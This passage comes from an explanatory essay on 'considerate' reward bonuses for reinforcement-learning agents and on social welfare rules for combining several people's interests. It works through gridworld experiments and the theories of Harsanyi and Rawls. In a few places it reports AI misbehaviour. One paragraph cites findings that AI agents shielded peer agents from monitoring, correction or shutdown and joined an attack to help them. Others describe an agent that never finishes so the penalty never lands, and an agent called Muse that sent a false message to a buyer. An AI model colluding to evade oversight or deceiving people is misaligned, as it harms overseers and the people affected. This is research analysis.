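The expected version favours the two people who live close together over the third. The worst-case version treats the two ends of the corridor alike but does not account for how likely each value function is. If the designer adds a visitor who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming from a door at 30 metres, the robot will carry the doll to 15 metres, which is further than before from two of the three regular users. The last version keeps everyone at least as well off as before, so it rules out a move that would save two people six metres each but make the third walk six metres more.

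Even the penalty on negative change permits some harm. The comparison covers a person's total expected reward, so an agent can cause a bad side effect and do just enough good to cancel it, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted in the preprint. A robot could use up a housemate's milk and make up for it by washing her dishes, even if she would not have agreed to the exchange. If each housemate has a separate value function, though, a favour to one cannot offset a loss to another.

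### Cooking for someone with different abilities

If every value function belongs to the agent and there is no discounting, the expected version becomes the simplest form of the future-task bonus that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the two in a simulated kitchen, with both caring coefficients set to 1. Each cell of the table gives the number of extra steps the agent took, then the number the next cook needed. The symbol ∞ means that the next cook could not finish.

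| Scenario | No bonus | Bonus for the agent's own future tasks | Bonus for the next cook's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, ∞ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next cook has allergies | 0, ∞ | 1, ∞ | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | 0, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The two bonuses lead to the same behaviour when the agent and the next cook have the same needs, as with the salad. In the peanut case, an agent that considers only its own return gives the kitchen an ordinary clean, which takes one step, but the next cook needs it disinfected, which takes two. In the salt case, a tall agent puts the shaker on the top shelf. The cookie case involves a favour instead of a harm. The agent has no use for the oven but spends one step turning it on, which saves the next cook two steps.

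The four scenarios were built to bring out the differences, so they don't indicate how often the differences would matter in a real kitchen. The agent also knew exactly what the next cook needed. The rival bonus lacked the baseline comparison in Krakovna and colleagues' full method.

### A garden, a fence and a separate weight for each person

An agent can also have a separate caring coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each person *i*. The bonus then becomes $\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$, where $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that $V^{(i)}_j$ is person *i*'s real value function. The weights could favour whoever is worst off, as the maximin and generalised Gini rules do.

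Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Alice, Bob and an AI agent all want to reach the same exit. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and her reward drops by 20 whenever someone tramples her flowers. The agent can go around the garden, or take a penalty of 50 to build a fence that keeps everyone out. The agent gives a weight of 1 to both its own reward and Bob's.

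With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the agent walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around, which makes sense as long as the detour takes fewer than 20 extra steps. It still doesn't build the fence, although Bob will later trample the flowers. With a coefficient of 10, it builds the fence.

The numbers explain why. Call the length of the detour *d*. The fence costs the agent 50 and Bob *d* extra steps, and it saves Alice 20. The agent therefore builds it only if

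$$20\,\alpha_{\text{Alice}} > 50 + d.$$

Since *d* is below 20, the switch comes at a coefficient between 2.5 and 3.5. At 10, the agent counts Alice's loss as 200, so the fence looks worthwhile. But in unweighted terms, the agent and Bob together give up more than 50 to save Alice 20, which leaves the three worse off by more than 30 overall. Under the 2024 definition, a well-aligned agent should contribute to the welfare of everyone concerned. By that standard, the most considerate of these three agents makes a mistake, unless there is a reason to count Alice's interests ten times as heavily as Bob's. Bob also loses the use of a path, which affects the reward only through the extra steps.

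### Counting what others can still do

Another version of the bonus ignores how much reward people will collect and looks at what they are able to start. It uses options, a standard device in reinforcement learning for describing a skill. An option consists of a set of states in which someone can begin, a policy to follow from there, and a condition for stopping. The set of starting states is called the initiation set, $\mathcal{I}$. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, its bonus is

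$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{\mathcal{I}} P(\mathcal{I})\, \mathbb{1}[\,s' \in \mathcal{I}\,],$$

where $P(\mathcal{I})$ is the probability that someone will try that option next, and the last factor is 1 if they can start it from $s'$ and 0 otherwise. If all options are equally likely, the bonus is proportional to the number that remain available.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a building with a locked mail room and one key. The agent fetches its own package and must then leave the key in one of three places. Only two of the five other users can enter Room 1, the closest. Four can enter Room 2, and all five can reach the common area, which is far away. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the agent left the key in Room 1 when $\alpha_2$ was 1, in Room 2 when $\alpha_2$ was 5, and in the common area when $\alpha_2$ was 25.

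In this version, $\alpha_2$ limits how much reward the agent will give up to make sure that someone can use an option. Serving all five users instead of four raises the bonus by $0.2\,\alpha_2$, which offsets one step when $\alpha_2$ is 5 and five steps when it is 25. The person shut out of Rooms 1 and 2 therefore gets access to her mail only if $\alpha_2$ is large enough to offset the walk.

This bonus is closer to measuring agency than the others, because it counts a skill as available whether or not the person would gain much by using it. The designer still has to list the skills and their probabilities, and the bonus doesn't protect any skill missing from the list. The designer can also give an option a negative weight, so that the agent tries to prevent it. In the paper's example, the agent uses a fence to stop a deer from eating the vegetables, but the same formula would work equally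 well for obstructing a neighbour. A further variant multiplies each available option by the value of using it, which makes the bonus depend on welfare again.

The same research group has also developed the idea outside reinforcement learning. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects by their impact on other agents' agency and shows how a planner that uses explicit symbolic descriptions can minimise them. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) examines effects on what other people know and believe, and extends the reward-based approach to cover some of them. Muse's false message to the buyer had an epistemic side effect.

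### One key and two agents at work

In a shared flat, people rarely wait until the robot has finished. For agents that act at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replaced the final bonus with a share of other people's rewards at every step:

$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s').$$

The designer now has to supply possible reward functions $r^{(i)}_j$ for each person instead of value functions.

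The experiment used a gridworld modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents, the caring agent and another, each have to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a locked factory, and leave. There is only one key. The other agent follows a fixed routine. It takes the key if it can, and if the key is missing once it has its wood and hammer, it waits at the place near the exit where agents leave the key. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the other agent receives a penalty of 100 if it never gets to make its box. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the caring agent learned one of three policies, depending on $\alpha_2$.

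| What the caring agent does | Its own reward | The other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

These rewards determine where the agent switches. It values each policy at its own reward plus $\alpha_2$ times the other agent's. Returning the key becomes better than leaving with it when

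$$-25 - 33\,\alpha_2 > -24 - 123\,\alpha_2, \quad\text{that is, when } \alpha_2 > \tfrac{1}{90}.$$

Letting the other agent go first becomes better than using the key and returning it when

$$-33 - 25\,\alpha_2 > -25 - 33\,\alpha_2, \quad\text{that is, when } \alpha_2 > 1.$$

With a care level of just 1/90, the agent gives up one point of its own reward and the other agent gains 90, which is almost all the benefit available in this environment. At a care level of 1, the caring agent also takes on eight points of waiting that the other agent would otherwise have borne, but the total stays at −58, so this doesn't reduce the overall waiting time.

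The first threshold is low because the other agent loses 100 if it fails to make a box. If it lost only 10, it would end up with −33 whether or not it got the key back, so the caring agent would have no reason to return the key after using it. The caring agent would leave with the key at any coefficient below 9/8, and above that it would let the other agent go first. The coefficient at which an agent becomes considerate therefore depends on the scale of the other agent's rewards, which may vary greatly between people.

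Caring more can also lower the agents' total reward. In a version of the same world where the agents took turns, the caring agent could carry extra wood and a hammer to the factory for its successor. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found that as $\alpha_2$ rose, the agent first returned the key, losing little or no reward, and later began hauling materials, which lost it more reward than its successor gained. They concluded that too much caring does not maximise the group's reward. Under the formula, with both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the agent already maximises the sum of the two rewards, so a larger $\alpha_2$ cannot increase that sum.

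### Reasons never to finish, and other weaknesses

The bonus an agent receives at the end can be negative, and the agent can avoid it by never finishing. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and finishing adds a weighted penalty of 50 for other people's losses. If the agent finishes at once, it gets −1 − 0.9 × 50 = −46. If it wanders around forever, it gets −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. It therefore does best by never finishing, which keeps the people waiting for the kitchen from ever using it.

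Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every action gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish eventually. Under these conditions, any optimal policy finishes with probability 1. A policy that might never finish has some chance of accumulating negative rewards forever, so its expected total is minus infinity, while a policy that is certain to finish has a finite total. The conditions exclude many realistic agents. The example above uses discounting, and a robot that can sit still without penalty violates the second condition. When agents act simultaneously and the reward is given at each step, the agent has no final penalty to put off.

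The fixed policies of everyone else matter most when the agent is generous. In the experiment with the key, an agent with a coefficient above 1 always gives way. A human flatmate who noticed this could start taking the key every time or keep it longer, but the other agent in the experiment never changes its routine. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent trained this way would be easy to exploit.

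The experiments were also very small. All the environments were deterministic gridworlds, and the caring agent either knew the other agents' value functions or chose among a handful. For the simultaneous experiment, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had to remove the option of carrying extra materials because the number of states grows quickly when two agents move at once.

A caring coefficient can also be negative, and the 2022 paper warns that someone could set it that way to make an agent deliberately reduce other people's wellbeing or agency. With $\alpha_2 = -1$ in the key experiment, leaving with the key scores −24 + 123 = 99, returning it scores 8, and letting the other agent go first scores −8. The hostile agent keeps the key, as an indifferent one does, so someone who saw only this episode could not tell them apart.

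Positive coefficients can also do harm if they favour the wrong party. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an AI agent that cares about other AI agents may have a motive to shield them from monitoring, correction or shutdown. It cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR found that agents joined an attack out of "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some gave up part of their own task scores to test techniques for the others. However, the agents may have treated the whole group as a single self, without caring about one another's welfare. The paper leaves open whether such regard is good or bad for safety overall, because agents might also behave more predictably when other agents treat them well.

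### Where the value functions come from

The largest gap in the method is how the agent gets the list of value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggested observing the environment, using simulation or crowdsourcing, but didn't attempt any of these. They warned that a wrong list might lead designers to believe a policy protects people when it doesn't. Several groups have since tried to fill this gap.

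One approach is for the agent to imagine itself in the other person's position. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, compared their method directly with the considerate-agent reward and presented it as more widely applicable, because it needs no access to other people's rewards. Their agent makes up *N* random reward functions and learns from its own experience how well it could do under each. It then receives a bonus of

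$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Q_i(s^{\text{other}},a) - Q_i(s^{\text{other}},\varnothing)\right],$$

where $s^{\text{other}}$ is the situation seen from the other person's position, $Q_i$ is the estimated value under random reward *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. This resembles attainable utility preservation, except that the agent evaluates someone else's position as well as its own.

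The test is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into it. In a layout where the rescue required a detour, an agent with a task reward and a penalty for damage never saved the person. With the empathy bonus added, it saved them in 99.8 percent of late training episodes. It also usually left empty vats intact when it could go around them. The agent can fall into a vat itself, so it can learn what being trapped is like. But the environment is simple, with a grid of seven squares by five and a person in the vat who never moves. Random goals also measure how much someone can do, which is what a trapped child lacks, but they wouldn't reveal that Alice cares about her flowers.

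*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) applies a similar idea to groups in which every agent learns at the same time. Each agent builds a model of its own reward and uses it to judge what it sees happening to the others. In one of the paper's three games, five agents eat apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward. Agents that judged others by their own reward model learned to cooperate about as well as agents that could see the others' true rewards.

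The results also show that benevolent agents can produce very unequal outcomes. In the most productive group, agents knew everyone's true rewards and gave weight to the others' average outcome, much like a caring coefficient. The group harvested 1,530 apples, but its poorest member earned nothing, and the two poorest members did 96 percent of the cleaning. Agents that used their own reward model, looked ahead to future apples and were averse to inequality harvested about 12 percent less but shared both the apples and the work almost equally. However, cooperation based on inequality aversion collapsed when each agent could see only part of the map.

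Judging others' welfare by one's own reward works when everyone wants roughly the same things. Mohamed and colleagues also tested a case where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Their method still divided the harvest more evenly than the methods with access to true rewards, but no method gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. They state that their approach can't handle agents whose rewards come from different events. In the peanut kitchen, for example, an agent without allergies can't learn from its own reward that the next cook needs a disinfected counter.

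The alternative is to infer what people want from what they do. The difficulty is that behaviour mixes a person's own wishes with their attitude to others, just as one look at the missing key can't distinguish indifference from hostility. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each person's effective reward as

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k,$$

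where $r_i$ is what the person wants for themselves, *n* is the size of the group, and $\lambda_i$ is their level of altruism, which is negative for someone who enjoys others' losses. The number $\lambda_i$ is in effect a caring coefficient that the observer has to estimate. They prove that it can be separated from $r_i$ if everyone is observed in two different groups whose members behave differently enough. A chef who blocks the stove whoever is on shift probably wants the stove, while one whose behaviour depends on what a colleague is trying to do may be reacting to the colleague.

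A test of this approach used three simulated chefs who worked in pairs, all of them selfish or slightly spiteful. An AI learned what the chefs wanted from records of their work and then replaced one of them, with its altruism set anywhere from hostile to kind. On a scale where 1 is the error of random guessing, the error in how well the remaining chef fared was 0.025 when the AI had learned from all three pairings and 0.33 when it had learned from only one. If an agent's estimate of what someone wants is wrong, more altruism only makes it pursue the wrong thing harder. With an existing method called MAMQL, the error was 0.45, and raising the AI's altruism did not help the chef and sometimes left her worse off.

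These results come from simulated chefs in a kitchen with 3,420 states. The model assumes that people know one another's wishes and are equally kind to everyone, which is rarely true of people who live together. It also requires a clean record of each agent's actions. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) tries to remove this requirement by inferring another agent's policy from observations of the environment alone, with the eventual aim of merging that policy with the observing agent's own.

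Language-model agents may not need an explicit value function for each person. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do one another favours while editing shared code, where some favours damage the work of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, 43.9 percent caused harm. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced this to 24.1 percent, but the agents also did fewer favours, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5. Automatic feedback that identified which edit had broken something worked better, reducing harm to 20.7 percent while raising favours to 87 percent. The agents stayed helpful because they learned what their earlier edits had done and chose safer ways to help. Such feedback requires a test that fails when someone suffers a loss. Software teams routinely write these tests, but nobody has written them for everyday losses such as a housemate's milk or a stranger's time.

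## Combining many people's interests into one objective

Even an agent that knew the value function of everyone around it would have to combine those functions into one objective before it could choose an action. In the garden example, Alice had a caring coefficient of 10 and Bob had 1, and nothing in the method justified the difference. Economists use the term "social welfare function" for a rule that turns several people's welfare into one ranking of outcomes. The usual rules all rely on some comparison between one person's welfare and another's.

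### Four rules and three outcomes

If $u_i$ is person *i*'s welfare, four common rules score an outcome as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{sum:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i u_i\\
\text{maximin:}\quad & \textstyle\min_i u_i\\
\text{generalised Gini:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_k w_k\, u_{(k)}, \quad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n\\
\text{Nash product:}\quad & \textstyle\prod_i u_i
\end{aligned}$$

The utilitarian rule sums everyone's utilities, while maximin uses only the utility of the worst-off person. The generalised Gini rule ranks people from worst off, $u_{(1)}$, to best off and takes a weighted sum, with larger weights for the worse off. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin. The Nash product favours balanced outcomes because one very low utility makes the whole product small.

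Suppose an agent can bring about one of three outcomes for two people. Outcome A gives them welfare of 10 and 1, B gives them 4 and 4, and C gives them 1 and 6. The table shows the winning outcome and its score under each rule, first with these numbers and then with the second person's numbers rewritten. The Gini weights are 3 and 1.

| Rule | Original numbers | Second person's numbers × 5 | Second person's numbers + 10 |
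|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A (11) | C (31) | A (21) |
| Maximin | B (4) | A (5) | A (10) |
| Generalised Gini | B (16) | C (33) | A (41) |
| Nash product | B (16) | B (80) | A (110) |

The second person wants the same things in all three columns, and only the scale changes, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The sum depends on the units but not on the starting point, since adding 10 to one person's numbers raises every total equally. Maximin depends on both, because it compares people's levels to find who is worse off. After the multiplication by five, the first person is the worst off under B, so the rule switches to A, which is better for him. The Gini rule has the same weakness. The Nash product does not depend on the units, because multiplying one person's numbers by five multiplies every product by five, but it needs a meaningful zero.

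That zero matters in practice because many simulated environments use negative rewards. In the experiment with one key, leaving with the key gave the two agents −24 and −123, which multiply to 2,952. Each of the two considerate policies gave −25 and −33 in some order, for a product of 825. Maximizing the Nash product directly would therefore produce an agent that leaves with the key. To avoid this, the designer again has to choose a baseline, such as what everyone would have had without the agent, and measure gains from there.

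According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the sum requires comparing people's gains and losses, while maximin requires comparing their levels of welfare. If neither comparison is meaningful and there is no common zero, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. With three or more options, no rule can rank them consistently for every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that this holds even if each person's own gains can be measured precisely. Being able to compare people's gains and losses, their levels, or their positions relative to a common zero is enough to escape the result.

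One way to get a common scale is to set each person's worst available outcome to 0 and their best to 1, then add the scores. This is called relative utilitarianism, and Karni and Weymark (2024) gave axioms for it that lead to equal weights. In the example, A and C tie at 1 and B scores 0.93, regardless of the original units. But the scale depends on which options exist. If the agent could also bring about D, an outcome nobody would choose that is worth 1 to the first person and −4 to the second, the second person's range would double and A would beat C by 1.5 to 1. The method also gives someone with a slight preference about lunch the same range as someone with a dangerous allergy.

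### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for adding. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes, and has three premises. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so that numbers called utilities can represent it, and a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The overall moral ranking obeys the same axioms. Finally, if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this last premise ex ante Pareto. It follows that some positive weights $w_i$ exist for which the overall ranking orders outcomes by

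$$W = \sum_i w_i\, u_i.$$

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why the result is a sum. Of apples, strawberries and coconuts, Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their favourite or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets their favourite while the other gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of getting their favourite in both lotteries, so by the third premise the lotteries are equally good. If the outcome where both get coconuts has a value of zero, then half the value of pleasing both equals half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. The value of pleasing both is therefore the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

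The theorem does not supply the weights. To set Ann's weight, someone has to judge how good it would be overall for her to get the best fruit while Bob gets the worst. Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the theorem establishes at most a weighted utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), who defend Harsanyi's link to utilitarianism, also arrive at a weighted sum. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) adds that no such theorem could guarantee equal weights without giving the scale of each person's utility an independent meaning.

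Still, the theorem rules out B if the numbers in the example are utilities, because no weighted sum ranks it first. With a weight of 1 on the first person and *k* on the second, A has the highest sum when *k* is below 1.8, and C does when *k* is above 1.8. Both people would prefer a lottery with a 3 in 8 chance of A, and otherwise C, to B, because it gives them expected utilities of 4.375 and 4.125. By Harsanyi's premises, the lottery is then better overall than B, which is possible only if A or C is also better than B.

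Someone who prefers B has to reject a premise. One candidate is ex ante Pareto. The lottery is certain to leave someone with 1, and a person who cares about equality may care more about where people end up than about their chances. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whom Greaves cites, also objected to this premise because people are the final authority on their tastes but not on the facts. If two people welcome a bet because each wrongly expects to win, their agreement is a poor reason to go ahead with it.

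Sen and John Weymark questioned the conclusion instead. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles, and the theorem does not show that they measure well-being. Suppose the numbers in the example measure well-being, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, as it might be for people who dislike risk. With a weight of 1.5 on the second person, B then scores 5.00 and A and C about 4.66 and 4.67, so a weighted sum of utilities picks B after all. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem ties our attitude to inequality to our attitude to risk. If people should be risk-neutral about their own well-being, the result is utilitarianism. If they should be risk-averse, it is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the badly off.

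Greaves replies that "twice as much well-being" had no fixed meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi could define it using utilities, and that the dispute is therefore about words. The choice of definition still affects how an agent behaves. An agent that maximises expected reward treats a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 as equally good, so a designer who equates welfare with expected reward has assumed neutrality about risk.

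Philosophers also disagree about whether the weights require comparing different people's well-being. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) argues that they don't, if each weight has its own units. A shop can add cloth and flour on one bill without comparing a metre with a kilo, because cloth has a price per metre and flour has a price per kilo. On this view, a caring coefficient similarly converts a person's well-being into a common unit. This makes the sum meaningful, but the designer still has to choose the coefficients.

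Recent work has strengthened the case for a weighted sum without settling the weights. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that violates the Pareto condition only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives a weighted sum for the options on a particular menu, using options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else. In the example, A and C are both such options. A designer who judged A and C equally good would thereby set the second person's weight at 1.8, the ratio relative utilitarianism implies.

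### Voting over policies

An agent that learns people's wishes by watching them can't tell what scale each person's rewards are on, because doubling all of someone's rewards wouldn't change their best policy. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, therefore propose using only how each person ranks the possible policies, as voters rank candidates.

Ordinary voting does little to help choose an outcome in the example. The first person ranks the outcomes A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, gives every outcome two points.

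*Policy Aggregation* gets more information out of the rankings by including policies that choose at random. It represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes every policy a point in a geometric solid. A policy's rank for person *i* is then a share of volume:

$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\text{volume of the policies that person } i \text{ likes no better than } \pi}{\text{volume of all policies}}.$$

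Rescaling or shifting someone's rewards leaves every $F_i$ unchanged. In the example, the policies are all the mixtures of A, B and C, which form a triangle. The first person prefers B to a third of the policies in the triangle, and the second prefers it to 60 percent of them. The max-quantile rule, which makes the lowest $F_i$ as high as possible, selects a mixture that chooses A about 44 percent of the time and C otherwise. Each person prefers this mixture to about 53 percent of the alternatives.

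Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia prove that there is always a policy that gives everyone an $F_i$ of at least 1/*e* (about 37 percent), regardless of how many people there are or how sharply they disagree. They also adapt the Borda count, which maximises the sum of the $F_i$, and the proportional veto core, which lets any group of *x* percent of people block *x* percent of the policies.

The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who could visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one scenario, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and each person's penalties for incidents were on a randomly chosen scale. Inequality, measured by the Gini index (where 0 is perfect equality), was 0.44 under the sum, 0.29 under a version of maximin, and 0.02 under both the Borda and max-quantile rules. Under the sum, the inspector achieved a high total by almost ignoring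 one person.

However, the test favours the voting rules because it measured each person's result as a share of that person's own possible range, and the differences in scale were arbitrary by design. If one person's penalties had been larger because an incident really would have hurt her more, it would have been right to send the inspector to her warehouse more often, as the sum did. A rule that ignores units treats real differences in harm the same way as arbitrary differences in scale. For example, it would give a housemate who likes peanuts the same say as one who could die from eating them.

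Ranks by volume also depend on how the designer describes the problem. Adding new actions to the model changes the shape of the solid, and therefore everyone's ranks, even if nobody wants the agent to take those actions. The ordinary Borda count has a related fault. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of fifteen voters reorders her ballot but keeps the two leading candidates in the same relative order, and the winner changes from one to the other. Voters can exploit this by misreporting their rankings, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no reasonable voting rule for three or more options can always prevent such manipulation. *Policy Aggregation* suggests that manipulation would be harder if the agent learned from behaviour, because people would have to act on their false preferences.

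Computation is another limitation. The max-quantile rule can be computed efficiently once the volumes are known, but no fast method can find the policy that is the outright favourite of the most people, or even approximate it well, unless P equals NP. Ranking policies for ten people in the warehouse world, which has only 243 states, took 500,000 sampled policies and up to two hours on 20 parallel processes.

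A designer can combine voting with caring coefficients. Alamdari and colleagues suggest in their paper on considerate agents that a vote could produce one value function for each group, and the coefficients could then set how much weight each group gets. Someone still has to compare units of value between groups, but not between individuals within a group.

### The worst off and the separateness of persons

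Even people who agree that welfare is comparable disagree about which rule to use. Harsanyi also argued for the sum by asking what a rational observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the example, her expected welfare would be 5.5 under A, 4 under B and 3.5 under C, so she would choose A.

John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but thought people behind it would protect themselves against the worst position, so in the example they would choose B. Greaves notes that Harsanyi's observer follows standard decision theory, while Rawls's choosers follow a highly unusual one. Their rule, maximin, can be extreme, because it prefers 4 for each of two people to 1,000 for one and 3.9 for the other. But Rawls was choosing principles for a society's basic institutions, where caution makes more sense than in dividing the milk because people can't leave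 or try again.

Rawls also measured people's positions by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, instead of by welfare. This makes their positions easier to compare, since an agent can check whether a housemate has access to the kitchen more easily than it can measure her happiness. But two people with the same goods may be able to do very different things with them, as the shorter cook found when the salt was on the top shelf.

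A theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers assumes that levels and gains are both comparable, that the rule treats everyone alike, and that people unaffected by a decision have no influence on it. Together with a few milder conditions, these assumptions leave only rules that agree with the sum except in ties, and leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the next-worst-off person. They exclude the generalised Gini rule because it weights people by rank, and a person's rank can depend on people the decision doesn't affect. They also exclude the Nash product because it needs a fixed zero, which comparable levels and gains don't provide.

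Rawls's deeper objection to the sum, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), was that utilitarianism applies to a whole society a way of choosing that suits a single person, and so ignores the separateness of persons. Someone can sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist because she will enjoy the years without toothache. But when an agent moves from B to A, the first person gains 6, while the second loses 3 and gets nothing in return.

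Harsanyi's defenders can answer that his theorem begins with separate persons. Ex ante Pareto makes the overall ranking depend only on how things are for each individual, and Harsanyi explicitly rejected the idea that a state has interests of its own. This answers the charge that the sum serves some larger being, but it doesn't answer the complaint about compensation, because the second person still got only 1, even if she accepted a fair gamble in theory.

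A better reply is that every rule on the list trades one person's loss against another's gain. Maximin ranks B above A, although the first person loses 6 and the second gains only 3. Whatever the agent does here, someone will be worse off than they could have been. The objection therefore doesn't favour one rule for combining welfare over another. It is more persuasive as a case for rights that limit what an agent may do to a person under any such rule. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) points out that, under rules based only on welfare, liberty and autonomy count only for what they contribute to welfare.

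### Taking turns

The complaint about compensation is much weaker if the same people face the same choice repeatedly. Over eight days, an agent could choose A three times and C five times. The first person would get 35 in total and the second 33, whereas each would get 32 if the agent chose B every day. This is the earlier lottery spread over time, except that both people actually receive their share.

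The order in which people receive their shares also matters. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to divide 80,000 vaccine doses equally between two countries over four months. In one, the first country gets all its doses in the first two months while the second waits. In the other, each country gets 10,000 doses a month. Under the first plan, people in the second country could fall ill while they wait. The paper therefore distinguishes long-term fairness, which is checked only at the end, from periodic fairness, checked at regular intervals, anytime fairness, checked at every step, and bounded fairness, checked at chosen events such as each millionth dose.

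*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies this to conflicting values. It calls a system temporally pluralistic if the system reflects different people's values at different times. A scoring scheme consists of a measure of how well each person has done so far, a filter that selects the moments to check, and a rule that combines everyone's results at those moments. In the paper's example, an assistant books dinners for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred food, and the score is the Nash product of all the counts.

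Suppose there are twenty dinners, and each of the five friends gets their favourite four times. If the friends take turns, each has had their favourite twice after ten dinners and four times after twenty, so the score is 2⁵ × 4⁵ = 32,768. If the assistant serves one friend's favourite four times before moving on to the next, two friends haven't had their favourite at all after ten dinners, so the score is 0.

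An agent needs memory to share fairly over time. If two customers want the only doughnut, the fair choice depends on who got the last one, which the agent can't see from the current situation. *Remembering to Be Fair* proves that a finite memory is enough only when the record of how people have done can take finitely many values and a simple machine can keep track of it. A count that grows forever doesn't meet this condition, although real tasks usually end before that matters. In a simulated shop with five customers, an agent learned to share doughnuts better when it replayed each experience as if the earlier doughnuts had been distributed differently.

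Turn-taking works only when the agent deals with the same people repeatedly. The buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's building may never deal with Muse again, so the agent may not be able to make it up to him. People's preferences can also change, and the agent may cause the change. Klassen and colleagues warn that similar tastes are easier to satisfy, which could give an agent a reason to make people more alike. For example, the friends' assistant would have an easier job if it could persuade all five to like pizza.

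### Whose interests count

Work from 2026 focuses more on who sets the weights and who gets counted. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats control of an AI system as a collective choice that people make repeatedly. In its example, a system that recommends universities may do no harm by leaving a suitable university off one list, but it is unfair if it does so every time. The paper also considers proportionality, under which a group making up *x* percent of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least *x* percent of the decisions. It allows extra weight for people whom a decision affects especially strongly, which restores the information about stakes that voting discards.

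Another proposal is to choose among the options at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues on maximal lotteries, which set the probabilities so that no other option would, on average, win a majority vote against the one drawn. Randomising is better suited to a chatbot that answers thousands of people than to an agent that makes one irreversible decision.

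Ratto and colleagues argue that a rule for combining interests isn't enough to make the result legitimate. They would weight contributions by expertise and fairness as well as by numbers, show users whose views went into an outcome, and record why the system included each role. They accept that these are policy choices, which statistics can't settle. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* raises a similar difficulty about evaluation, since different groups of judges may disagree about whether a standard is pluralistic.

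These proposals mostly assume a known set of stakeholders. That is realistic for a city or a group of friends, but a personal agent serves one principal and affects a changing set of bystanders, most of whom it will never identify. Aggregating people's power to reach their goals, instead of their welfare, has the same problem, because a designer must still decide whose power to include. Muse could have followed any of these rules and still sent the buyer on a wasted trip if he was not counted as a stakeholder.

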